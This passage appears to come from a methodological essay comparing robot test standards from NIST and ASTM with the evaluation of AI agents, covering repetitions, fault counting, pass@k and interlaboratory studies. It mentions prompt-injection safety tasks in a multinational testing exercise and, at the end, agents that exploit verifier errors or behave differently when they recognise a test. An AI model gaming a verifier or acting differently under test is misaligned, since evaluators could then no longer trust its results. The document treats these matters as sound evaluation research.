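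The average effect of a scaffold therefore seems smaller than the most striking examples suggest, but a common scaffold can still be unfair to a particular model. The 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench is 16 tasks out of 45, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The 9-point gap for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test detects even a difference of about a dozen points only half the time.

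Zhang's team accepts either using one scaffold for every model or testing every model with every scaffold. With five models, three scaffolds and two runs of each combination, the second design needs 30 runs instead of 10. A compromise with fewer runs would be to test every model twice with the common scaffold and once with its developer's own. If a model scored much higher with its developer's scaffold, the common one might be holding it back.

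Reporting each model's score with its best-scoring scaffold tends to overstate performance. Suppose a developer tries ten scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 60% and a standard error of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 63% on average, by luck alone. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ten models and seven scaffolds, guards against this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another.

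Retesting is harder for agents than for robots because scaffolds change so often. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. Nobody could run a full suite for every release, so developers might adopt NIST's shorter check for returning robots and save the full suite for a new model or a major scaffold change.

### "Abstained"

A robot developer can skip a test that doesn't apply, or take a test and withhold the result. In both cases NIST marks the page for that test "ABSTAINED". The mark means the test was available and the developer acknowledges leaving out the data. NIST wants developers to try difficult tests and learn from them without being punished for a bad result. But it advises buyers who consider a test critical to treat an abstention as a failure until the robot passes.

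AI developers usually leave no such mark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current reports. Readers often can't fill the gaps from other sources. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs.

Some evaluators explain what they left out. Kapoor's team did not run Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000. The team also dropped a customer-service scaffold after finding that its worked examples came from the benchmark. These notes are more useful than NIST's mark because they give the reason for each omission.

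An "ABSTAINED" mark would work only if someone other than the developer set the list of tests. Suppose a buyer asks for 20 tests and the developer publishes eight good results. Today the buyer may see only those eight. Under NIST's rule, the report would also have 12 pages marked "ABSTAINED", and the buyer could ask about each. Treating an abstention as a failure on a test of dangerous abilities would mean assuming that the model has the ability until someone shows otherwise.

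Even with the mark, developers could report only their best attempt. NIST allows a robot to repeat a test as often as necessary to get a satisfactory result, and repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An AI developer could likewise try many prompts and scaffolds, then publish one score with no abstentions. The form would also need to include the number of attempts and configurations the developer tried.

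NIST also uses the same mark for a robot without an arm and one that tried to open the door and failed. Separate marks for "not run" and "run but withheld" would give buyers more information, but they would also make a failed attempt look worse than no attempt, which NIST wanted to spare developers.

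## How many repetitions are enough, and what counts as a failure?

If a developer can repeat a test until the robot passes, the robot will sometimes pass by luck. How often this happens depends on how many repetitions make up a trial and how many may fail. NIST normally uses 30 repetitions to show at least 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Reliability is the robot's true chance of success on one repetition, which a tester can only estimate. 80% confidence means that a robot with less than 80% reliability should pass no more than a fifth of the time.

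If a robot succeeds in all of its first 10 repetitions, the administrator can declare that it dominates the apparatus at that setting and move on to a harder one. If it fails any of them, it does a second set of 10 and passes with at most one failure in 20. If it has failed more than once, it does a third set of 10 and passes with at most three failures in 30.

### The arithmetic behind 10, 20 and 30

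Suppose a robot has the same chance of success, p, on every repetition, and no repetition affects the next. The chance of exactly x failures in n repetitions then follows the binomial distribution:

P(x) = C(n, x) × (1 − p)ˣ × pⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n repetitions fail. For a robot with a true reliability of exactly 80%, the three limits give these results:

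| Limit | Calculation | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10 | 0.8¹⁰ | 0.107 |
| At most 1 in 20 | 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ | 0.069 |
| At most 3 in 30 | 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.034 + 0.079, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures | 0.123 |

Each limit is stricter than it would need to be on its own, because the robot has three chances to pass. With only one chance, eight successes in a row would be enough for 80% confidence, since a robot with a true success rate of 80% would achieve that only 16.8% of the time (0.8⁸ = 0.168). Under the three limits, the same robot passes after 10 repetitions 10.7% of the time, after 20 another 2.9% and after 30 another 5.9%. The total is 19.5%, so the whole procedure has a confidence of 80.5%, almost exactly what NIST promises.

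This may explain why NIST's guide gives a confidence of 80% in the text but 85% on the sample stairs form. The 85% figure fits the three limits taken separately, and the 80% figure fits the whole procedure.

A robot that fails can try again, but NIST requires every trial after the first to run for all 30 repetitions. With a second trial, a robot that succeeds in 80% of repetitions has a 1 − (1 − 0.195) × (1 − 0.123), or about 29%, chance of passing at least once. With a third, the chance is about 38%. If later trials could also end early, the figures would be 35% and 48%. The rule lowers the chance of passing through retries, but a pass on the third trial is still much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Developers can withhold failed trials, so a buyer should check the trial number, which has its own space on the form.

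The same procedure also fails some good robots:

| True reliability | Chance of passing the first trial |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% |

A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a robot well above the 80% mark.

Higher reliability takes many more repetitions to demonstrate. If a tester allows no failures, the number needed is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up, where R is the required reliability and C the confidence. At 80% confidence, this gives 16 repetitions for 90% reliability, 161 for 99% and 1,609 for 99.9%. ASTM's docking test requires 29 successes in a row, so a forklift with 90% reliability would pass only about 5% of the time.

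All these figures assume that repetitions are independent, which is only roughly true of a robot. Its battery runs down, and a track that has come off once may come off again. An agent that starts each attempt in a fresh container fits the assumption better, although a slowdown at the model provider could still affect many attempts at once.

ASTM lets the sponsor of a stairs test set both levels, so they don't have to be 80%. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023) uses a different rule, because the robot keeps driving until its battery is empty. At least 90% of its laps should succeed for the distance and running time to be valid. This is the same proportion as 27 in 30, but it gets stricter as the run gets longer. A robot with 80% reliability has a 12% chance of reaching 90% over 30 laps and a 0.6% chance over 100.

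### Faults, resets and pauses

ASTM defines a fault condition as one that makes the task fail. This includes malfunctions, such as the robot losing a track, and mistakes in carrying out the task, such as straying too far from the path or failing to recognise a target. The robot gets no credit for the unfinished repetition, whether the robot or its driver caused the fault.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2020), which covers ramps, also counts it as a fault if the robot hits a barrier so hard that the barrier needs repair. Tightening the safety rope to stop the robot from falling is a fault too, but replacing a worn rope is only an administrative pause.

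The difference decides the result on NIST's sample stairs form. The robot's first fault required a second set of 10 repetitions, the second fault required a third set, and the third fault was the last one allowed. If the administrator had also counted the rope replacement as a fault, the robot would have failed.

For repairs such as putting a lost track back on, NIST allows a field maintenance reset, in which the operator leaves the control station and returns the robot to the start. Any number of people may then work on it there for up to 10 minutes. They can use only the tools in the team's photographed kit, and no spare parts except things like tape and cable ties. These limits are meant to imitate a repair far from a workshop. NIST allows up to three of these resets in 30 repetitions, each with a report listing the symptom, remedy, tools and time. If the right track comes off in several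 different tests, the developer's engineers can see the pattern in the reports.

Resets also affect how efficient a robot appears. The last fault on the sample form has a timestamp of 42 minutes, but the recorded elapsed time is 15 minutes, presumably because the clock stopped for repairs. Over 15 minutes, the robot averaged 1.8 repetitions a minute. Based on 42 minutes, the rate would be about 0.6, which is closer to what a bomb squad would experience. On the forms in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), the timer keeps running after a fault. The robot scores nothing for that repetition and drives on to the next starting point, so its average speed includes the lost time.

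After each trial, the administrator and operator go through the form together and both initial it. The administrators later discuss anomalies as a group to make sure they handle exceptions the same way.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Agent evaluators often make one attempt at each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this leaves to chance. They ran three open models with two scaffolds on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model at its usual temperature (the setting for randomness) and at zero. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole collection ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Five of the combinations show the pattern:

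| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8–32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2–21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4–26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8–25.2% |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8–65.0% |

Across all 12, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with the nano-agent scaffold.

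Small differences early in a run can grow. In one task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a Python web framework. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code more generally. The first run looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

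Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes nine and a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so running two agents 36 times each would take 36,000 attempts.

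These models are weaker than today's leading ones, and an agent that solves nearly everything has less room to vary. But evaluators of newer models still have to allow for noise. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make agents cheaper, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each unmodified agent three times to estimate the noise. For modified agents that they ran only once, they used the same estimate with a stricter threshold for calling a change real. They checked this shortcut on nine cases with repeated runs, and in eight the modification had not noticeably increased the noise. This costs much less than nine or 36 runs, but three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

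### At least once, or every time?

The average score over several runs is called pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt. Two related measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

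Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and k is 3. Of the 120 possible sets of three runs, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. Pass@3 is therefore 116/120, or 97%, while pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The evaluator calculates both figures for every task and averages each across tasks.

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as a repair with thorough tests. Pass^k suits an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt affects a customer. Pass^k is also closer to the robot rule. A robot with 80% reliability has a pass^10 of 0.107, which is its chance of passing after the first 10 repetitions.

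Pass@k and pass^k can make the same agent look very different. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A developer could advertise whichever figure looked best, so a score should be reported with both the measure and the value of k.

### One staircase and 500 repairs

DeepSWE-preview's scores also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

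A robot that scores 27 out of 30 has repeated one task, such as climbing a 45-degree staircase, 30 times. An agent that attempts 30 different tasks once each and solves 27 also scores 90%, but its score could mean that it would always solve the same 27 tasks or that it has a 90% chance of solving each of the 30. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this difference matters because users can work around failures on a fixed, known set of tasks, but not failures on different tasks each time.

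An evaluator could still apply the limit of three failures in 30 to a benchmark, and the binomial arithmetic would hold if the 30 tasks were a random sample from a larger collection. But "80% reliability" would then mean an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task, and the agent might always fail the task a particular buyer cares about.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 50 tasks and never solves the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, however often the evaluator repeats the test. But if the tasks are a random sample, the estimate of its generalized accuracy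 has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The evaluator can reduce this error only by adding tasks, not by repeating the same ones.

A robot tester avoids this problem by specifying the staircase instead of sampling one. The tester then reports a result for 45-degree stairs of a stated width and surface, not an average over all stairs.

Keller and colleagues propose analysing benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model sets

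log[p / (1 − p)] = a − d

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Fitting this to many answers gives estimates of both. It also divides the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The researchers tried it on 22 language models and three sets of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, it often gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods, at the cost of more assumptions about the data.

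In one example, the AI models averaged about 83% on both formal logic problems and problems using small tables of data about penguins. On the penguin problems, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their success varied more from one question to another, differences that a simple average doesn't show. The demonstration used questions with short answers. Agent tasks would be a harder test of the method because they involve long runs and changing environments.

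Comparisons between agents have the same weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between agents may be a statistical interaction between agent and task. An agent that is better at database repairs, for example, could lead simply because the benchmark has more of them than website repairs.

Evaluators would follow the robot rule more closely if they applied it to each task separately. An agent would attempt each repair 10, 20 or 30 times, starting from a fresh container each time, and the result would be the list of repairs on which it passed. This could take fewer attempts than it seems, because a task that the agent always solves takes 10, and one that it never solves takes four, since a fourth failure makes a pass impossible. Tasks that the agent solves only some of the time would take the most attempts. Passing would still depend partly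 on luck, and an agent with a true reliability of 80% on each of 100 tasks would pass about 20 of them.

### Measuring consistency and harm

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from accuracy. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, they define 12 metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over about two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more.

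One metric is outcome consistency. For each task, the evaluator calculates (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, 0 if half the runs succeed, and 0.36 if 80% succeed.

The number of runs affects this metric too. The Princeton team uses five runs per task. A small number of runs will rarely split evenly between success and failure, even for an agent that succeeds exactly half the time, and five runs never can. That agent's expected score is 0.2 instead of 0, so it looks more consistent than it is. Consistency scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable without a correction for this.

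In another metric, fault robustness, "fault" means almost the opposite of what it means to robot testers. The evaluator deliberately makes tools time out or return errors, then divides the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy. If accuracy drops from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8. Robot testers would class these as failures of the test equipment, but here the evaluator has made them part of the task. Princeton University reports that agents often coped well with such failures but could still fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

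The robot rule counts every fault equally, whether a camera falls off or the robot rolls down the stairs. That is a poor fit for agents, whose failures range from a misformatted date to a deleted company database. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from how often an agent violates constraints and how serious the violations are. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. But rare failures are hard to measure with five runs. Even in 30 runs, an agent that causes serious damage in 1% of attempts has a 74% chance of causing none.

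### Which agent errors are faults?

The robot rules suggest a way to classify most of an agent's failed attempts. A failure counts as a fault if it comes from the configuration under test, which includes the scaffold as well as the model, and as an equipment failure if it comes from the environment or the verifier.

| Event | Robot counterpart | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a wrong repair | The robot can't reach the landing | Fault |
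| The scaffold misreads a tool call and stops | A track comes off | Fault |
| The agent deletes a file that its task depends on | The robot breaks a barrier | Fault |
| A person gives the agent a hint | Someone tells the operator how the robot is doing | Fault |
| The host computer crashes for an unrelated reason | The safety rope wears out | Pause, then repeat the attempt |
| The verifier rejects a correct repair | The administrator misreads the rules | Correct the verifier and regrade |
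| A tool fails as planned | The stairs are wet | Count whatever the agent achieves |

An outage at the model provider is harder to classify. A robot's radio is part of its configuration, so a lost connection counts against the robot. By that reasoning, an outage is a fault, and a company that buys the agent will experience outages too. But a researcher comparing two models would learn little from a temporary outage at one provider. The evaluator could report both the success rate over all attempts and the rate excluding attempts lost to outages. If an agent succeeds in 24 of 30 attempts and loses three to outages, the two rates are 80% and 89%.

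Verifier errors also distort some measures more than others. Researchers at Princeton University found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The verifier marks a correct solution to such a task as wrong, so an agent that reports high confidence in it looks overconfident. When the team used only tasks it had checked, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

The timing of these decisions also matters, because knowing the result can bias them. A robot test administrator who sees the rope fray pauses the trial immediately. Agent evaluators usually read the record afterwards, when they already know the result, and they have more reason to look for equipment problems in failed attempts. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70%, and an evaluator wrongly blames the equipment for a third of its failures and reruns those attempts once. The reported rate rises to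 77%. To avoid this, evaluators could write the rules for pauses before the trial, apply them to successful attempts too, and publish the number of pauses next to the score.

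## Do different laboratories get the same result?

Two laboratories can agree on the number of repetitions and the definition of a fault and still measure different success rates for the same system. In an interlaboratory study, several laboratories test the same items by the same method, and an analyst estimates how much of the variation in results arises within each laboratory and how much between them.

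The usual American procedure is ASTM's *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (2023). ASTM requires every test method to include a precision statement with figures for repeatability and reproducibility. Precision is separate from bias, which is the difference between the average result and an accepted reference value. If ten laboratories all got results 5% too high, their precision would be excellent but they would have a 5% bias.

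### Dividing up the spread

Suppose that four laboratories run the same agent through the same 500 repair tasks, three times each. These results are invented:

| Laboratory | Success rates (%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 62, 63 | 62 | 1 |
| B | 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 4 |
| C | 63, 64, 65 | 64 | 1 |
| D | 55, 56, 57 | 56 | 1 |

The repeatability variance, s_r², is the average of the laboratories' own variances. For p laboratories,

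s_r² = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_p²) / p = (1 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75

The four means also differ from each other. Their variance, s_x̄², is 12. A little of this is noise that remains after averaging only three runs, so the analyst subtracts the repeatability variance divided by n, the number of runs per laboratory. This leaves the variance between laboratories:

s_L² = s_x̄² − s_r² / n = 12 − 1.75 / 3 = 11.42

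The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two parts:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L² = 1.75 + 11.42 = 13.17

Differences between laboratories therefore account for about 87% of the variance. The standard deviation is 1.3 points within a laboratory and 3.6 points overall. Multiplying these by 2.8 gives the limits that differences between two results should stay under about 95% of the time, which are 3.7 points for results from one laboratory and 10.2 points for results from different laboratories. If one laboratory reports 62% for an agent and a different laboratory reports 56% for another agent, the 6-point lead is weak evidence that the first agent is better.

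Laboratory D's mean looks unusually low. ASTM's check divides a laboratory's distance from the overall mean by the standard deviation of the laboratory means, which gives −5 / 3.46 = −1.44 for D. The threshold for investigation with four laboratories is 1.49, so D's ratio is slightly too small to require one. With four laboratories, the size of this ratio can never exceed 1.5, however far one laboratory is from the others. ASTM recommends 30 or more laboratories and rules out any precision statement based on fewer than six. It advises starting with at least eight, because some may drop out.

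A single bad reading can also distort the estimate of how much laboratories differ. In ASTM's worked example, eight laboratories measured glucose in blood serum. One of them recorded 148.30 for a sample that the other seven put between about 131 and 138. After a correction, the reproducibility standard deviation fell from 3.48 to 2.15. The corrected statistics match a reading of 138.30, so someone probably entered one wrong digit.

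ASTM's procedure requires numerical test results. For a pass/fail test, a laboratory can score each success as 1 and each failure as 0 and use the average as the result. A robot that climbs the stairs 27 times out of 30 then has a result of 0.9.

### Do robot test sites agree?

ASTM designed the response-robot tests to make agreement between laboratories likely. *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Variable Hurdle Obstacles* (2021) argues that sites can easily copy cheap, simple apparatus, which "eases comparisons across various testing locations and dates". The standard also says results aren't comparable if one test uses an open hurdle and another has walls around the approach areas, if the tests use different widths, or if one lets the robot drive in any orientation and the other makes it alternate between forward and reverse.

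Sites that make the same choices can still build slightly different hurdles. On the 1.2-metre-wide version, the hurdle's edge pipes can be up to 12 mm higher or lower than the stated height, so two acceptable hurdles could differ by 24 mm. A robot near its limit might clear one but not the other. This should be uncommon, because the hurdle rises in steps of 10 cm and most robots won't be within 24 mm of their limit at any given step.

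The case for expecting independent sites to agree is much stronger than the evidence that they do. NIST says that users can compare results across sites, but according to its guide of about 2013, all the data then came from NIST or from events it hosted. Those results show that the tests worked when their designers were in charge, but not what happens when other people build the apparatus from the instructions and run the tests on their own. Published comparisons of one robot at several independent sites seem to be rare. A buyer with results from two sites can look for the precision statement in the relevant standard and check which laboratories supplied the data.

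The records needed to compare laboratories may already exist. For its inclined-plane test, ASTM (2011) has the administrator record the facility, location, light level, temperature, humidity, and the names of the operator and administrator. If the same robot configuration has been tested at several sites, an analyst could group its test forms by site and estimate how much the results vary between sites.

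A planned study would be better, but a robot is harder to share than serum for a glucose test. A coordinator can divide one batch of serum among eight laboratories and send it out on the same day, whereas a robot has to visit them in turn, and its tracks wear down on the way. The coordinator could have the first site test the robot again at the end to see how much it had changed. The study would measure differences in apparatus and administration, and also in driver skill if each site supplies its own driver instead of having the same expert travel with the robot.

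ASTM recommends a ruggedness test before any interlaboratory study. In this test, one laboratory varies the conditions to find out which need tight limits. Lighting would be a good condition to vary in the robot tests, because NIST's guide gives two different minimums for a lit test and ASTM's hurdle standard gives a third, 150 lux. If robots climb equally well at all three levels, the discrepancy doesn't matter.

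Tests of driverless vehicles are often meant to be repeated at one particular place. ASTM lets a buyer run the docking test at a real dock and asks for an outline of the test area so that someone else can repeat the test in an almost identical space. A buyer with one warehouse may not care much whether a laboratory elsewhere would get the same result.

### Nine governments test agents together

The closest thing to an interlaboratory study of agents is a joint exercise that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science carried out in 2025. The Network's two earlier exercises, in November 2024 and February 2025, showed that small changes in method could have a large effect on results, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

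*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the third exercise. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The United States, the Network's tenth member, did not, although the exercise used software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The participants wanted to learn more about testing methods than about the models, whose names they withheld.

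#### Fraud and leaked information

Singapore led the first strand, which tested whether two agents behaved safely in nine languages. Some of the 156 tasks in each language asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or with a risk that a careless agent would reveal a password.

Singapore ran the main tests, once per task for each agent and language. The other countries translated the tasks and tools and judged the results in their own languages. This strand therefore shows what can go wrong when different laboratories adapt and grade the same test, but not how much scores vary when different laboratories run an agent.

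Translating the tasks was a little like having each site build its own staircase for a robot test, because it could introduce differences between the test environments. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, and the tool failed. In Telugu, the translators wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool, but some agents converted the names back to English, so they no longer matched the tool's records. On the information-leakage tasks, about 14% of one agent's attempts in Telugu failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.3% in English.

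Graders also differed. Australia and Japan both checked Singapore's judgements of the English results. On 25 tasks with no malicious request, Japan reports that the weaker agent passed seven (28%), while Australia reports three (12%). Singapore had run the tasks only once, so the annotators most likely judged the same attempts differently. They could easily have disagreed about, for example, whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

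Two judge models also graded the attempts. On average across the languages, one disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of attempts and the other on about 28%. The models were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for having started, while a judge model might pass it because the task was unfinished.

Averages can hide a judge model's errors. Japan found that on the 25 ordinary English tasks, one judge model passed the weaker agent 72% of the time, while humans passed it 28% of the time. On 25 tasks with hidden malicious instructions, the same judge passed the stronger agent 28% of the time, while humans passed it 84% of the time. Opposite errors like these could partly cancel out in an overall score, so two laboratories could report similar totals while disagreeing about most of the attempts.

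#### Hacking exercises

The UK led the cybersecurity strand. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on tasks in which an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. The tasks came from Cybench, which has 40 at a professional level, and Intercode, which has 79 that turned out to be much easier. The baseline settings were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. Each institute then varied different settings.

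Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task but hardly at all from five to ten. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and not on others, so its result from a single attempt at each task would have depended heavily on luck.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for Model E, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Model E often repeated a plan that had already failed, and the higher limit let it do so for longer.

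Temperature affected one model much more than the other, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which. In their detailed analysis, Model E gets worse at high temperatures, but their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F. The analysis is probably right, because a separate count of the agents' tool calls also points to Model E. The analysis also suggests that Model E was more affected because its other settings, unlike Model F's, allowed it to choose very unlikely words. Two laboratories that both report "temperature 1.0" could therefore be testing different configurations if their other settings differ.

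When the institutes removed the Bash or the Python tool, success rates fell only slightly. Both programs were still installed in the container, and the agents found ways to run one through the other. But without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A laboratory with a broken tool might therefore report nearly the same score as other laboratories. Comparing token use would be an easy way to notice the problem.

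A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. The search looked for words such as "Timeout", so some of those attempts may have failed for other reasons. Two cases are clear, though. In one task, the container couldn't look up a website's address, although the file the agent needed opened normally in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts.

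An interlaboratory study could reveal a faulty network if only one laboratory has it, because that laboratory's score will stand out. But it would miss the wrong file name, because that is part of the task. Every laboratory would have the same wrong name, and they could all agree on a score that is too low. This bias is harder to measure for agents than for glucose because an agent's success rate has no accepted reference value. Evaluators have to find such mistakes by reading failed attempts and running a known solution.

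#### Was it an interlaboratory study?

Neither strand tested whether different laboratories get the same result in ASTM's sense. One country ran the main tests in the first strand. In the second, three institutes ran tests, which is half of ASTM's minimum number of laboratories, and they varied different settings. Seah and colleagues analysed the results with a statistical model that has terms for the benchmark, tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the laboratory. If one institute ran all the high-temperature attempts and also had slower computers, the model's estimate of the temperature effect would include any failures the slower computers caused.

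The cybersecurity strand was more like a ruggedness test. It varied the conditions one at a time, and some changes, such as raising the token limit above 2.5 million, made little difference to these two models. Such findings would help the organisers of an interlaboratory study decide which settings to control most carefully. The results may not carry over to stronger models, which might make better use of a larger token budget.

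### A study for agents

An interlaboratory study of agents could follow ASTM's procedure closely. Eight laboratories would test the same three agents, one weak, one average and one strong, because precision can change with ability. Each agent would use a model with downloadable weights, so every laboratory could have an identical copy and verify it by its hash.

The organisers would send each laboratory the same container images, scaffold, verifier and tasks. They would also fix the memory and time limits and every setting that affects the model's choice of words. Each laboratory would supply its own computers, network and software for running the containers and the model. These must be independent, because if all eight laboratories rented machines from the same cloud provider, the machines would share its quirks and the study would underestimate how much results vary elsewhere.

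One test result could be the average success rate on 50 tasks with ten attempts at each. With three results for each of three agents, eight laboratories would make 4,500 attempts each, or 36,000 in total. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's large comparison of agents cost about $1.84 per attempt, and at that rate the study would cost about $66,000. Long tasks could cost far more. If money ran short, the organisers should cut the number of results per laboratory before the number of laboratories, since ASTM considers extra laboratories and test items a better use of effort than many repeats at a few sites.

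The participants should be ordinary competent laboratories rather than only the best ones, because the precision figures are meant to describe normal use. They would need to practice first, since ASTM warns that many interlaboratory studies have been "essentially worthless" because participants were unfamiliar with the method. A pilot with one agent would give them that practice and expose unclear instructions.

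The joint exercise suggests that every laboratory should also grade the same set of saved attempts. Any disagreement about those grades must come from the graders, so the organisers can separate it from differences in how the agents ran. This would matter most for tasks that a human or a judge model has to grade.

The study would measure how well laboratories can reproduce a test when they receive identical files. Robot test sites have a harder task because they build their apparatus from drawings. To imitate that, a few laboratories could write their own environments from a description of the tasks. Their scores would probably vary more, and the increase in variation would show how much the shared files contribute to agreement.

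#### Models that laboratories can't hold

Many leading models are available only through a company's service, so laboratories that test them don't have their own copies and can't check that a model stays the same from one week to the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One might use less precise arithmetic to save money, or accept less text at a time. The Network advises evaluators to record the provider and to compare results from a small sample with published scores before the main run.

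An interlaboratory study could include a hosted model if all the laboratories tested it in the same few days and ran one of the downloadable models alongside it. If the hosted model's score drops by five points at every laboratory on the third day while the downloadable model's score stays level, the provider has probably changed something. If the drop occurs at only one laboratory and affects both models, the cause is more likely to be at that laboratory.

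Nobody could repeat the study after the company withdrew the model. Laboratories could regrade the saved attempts, but a ninth laboratory couldn't join, and a critic couldn't run the agent again. The precision figures would still be of some use for the next model, because they describe the test method. But the organisers would have to check them on an available model, since a much stronger agent might use more memory, take longer or fail in different places.

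## What happens when the tested system can know, recognise or alter the test?

To compare laboratories, organisers have to give them all the same test. Circulating a robot test this widely does little harm. NIST says its robot tests "are not intended to surprise anybody" and wants people to practise them.

The same openness can invalidate a test of an AI agent. The model may have learned the answers in training, or the agent may find them during the test. The agent may exploit a mistake in the verifier instead of doing the task, or recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in real use.

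### When practice helps and when it spoils a test

A driver who practises on 45-degree stairs gets better at driving a robot up them, which is the ability the test measures. Reading the standard beforehand doesn't make the robot able to climb them.

Publishing a test does more harm when knowing the test can replace the ability it is meant to measure. In NIST's maze test, an operator who remembers the targets' positions doesn't have to search for them, so the score partly measures memory. Jacoff's printable maze targets from 2021 come in three versions, A, B and C, which an administrator could swap between trials. Swapping them would catch an operator who recited the old labels, but one who remembered the positions would still save time unless the administrator also moved the targets.

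A developer can also tune a design to one obstacle, for example by spacing the ridges on a robot's tracks to grip the 20 cm risers of ASTM's staircase. The robot might then pass at every incline but slip on a staircase with 17 cm risers. A buyer could check for this by also running a few repetitions on the stairs in their own building.

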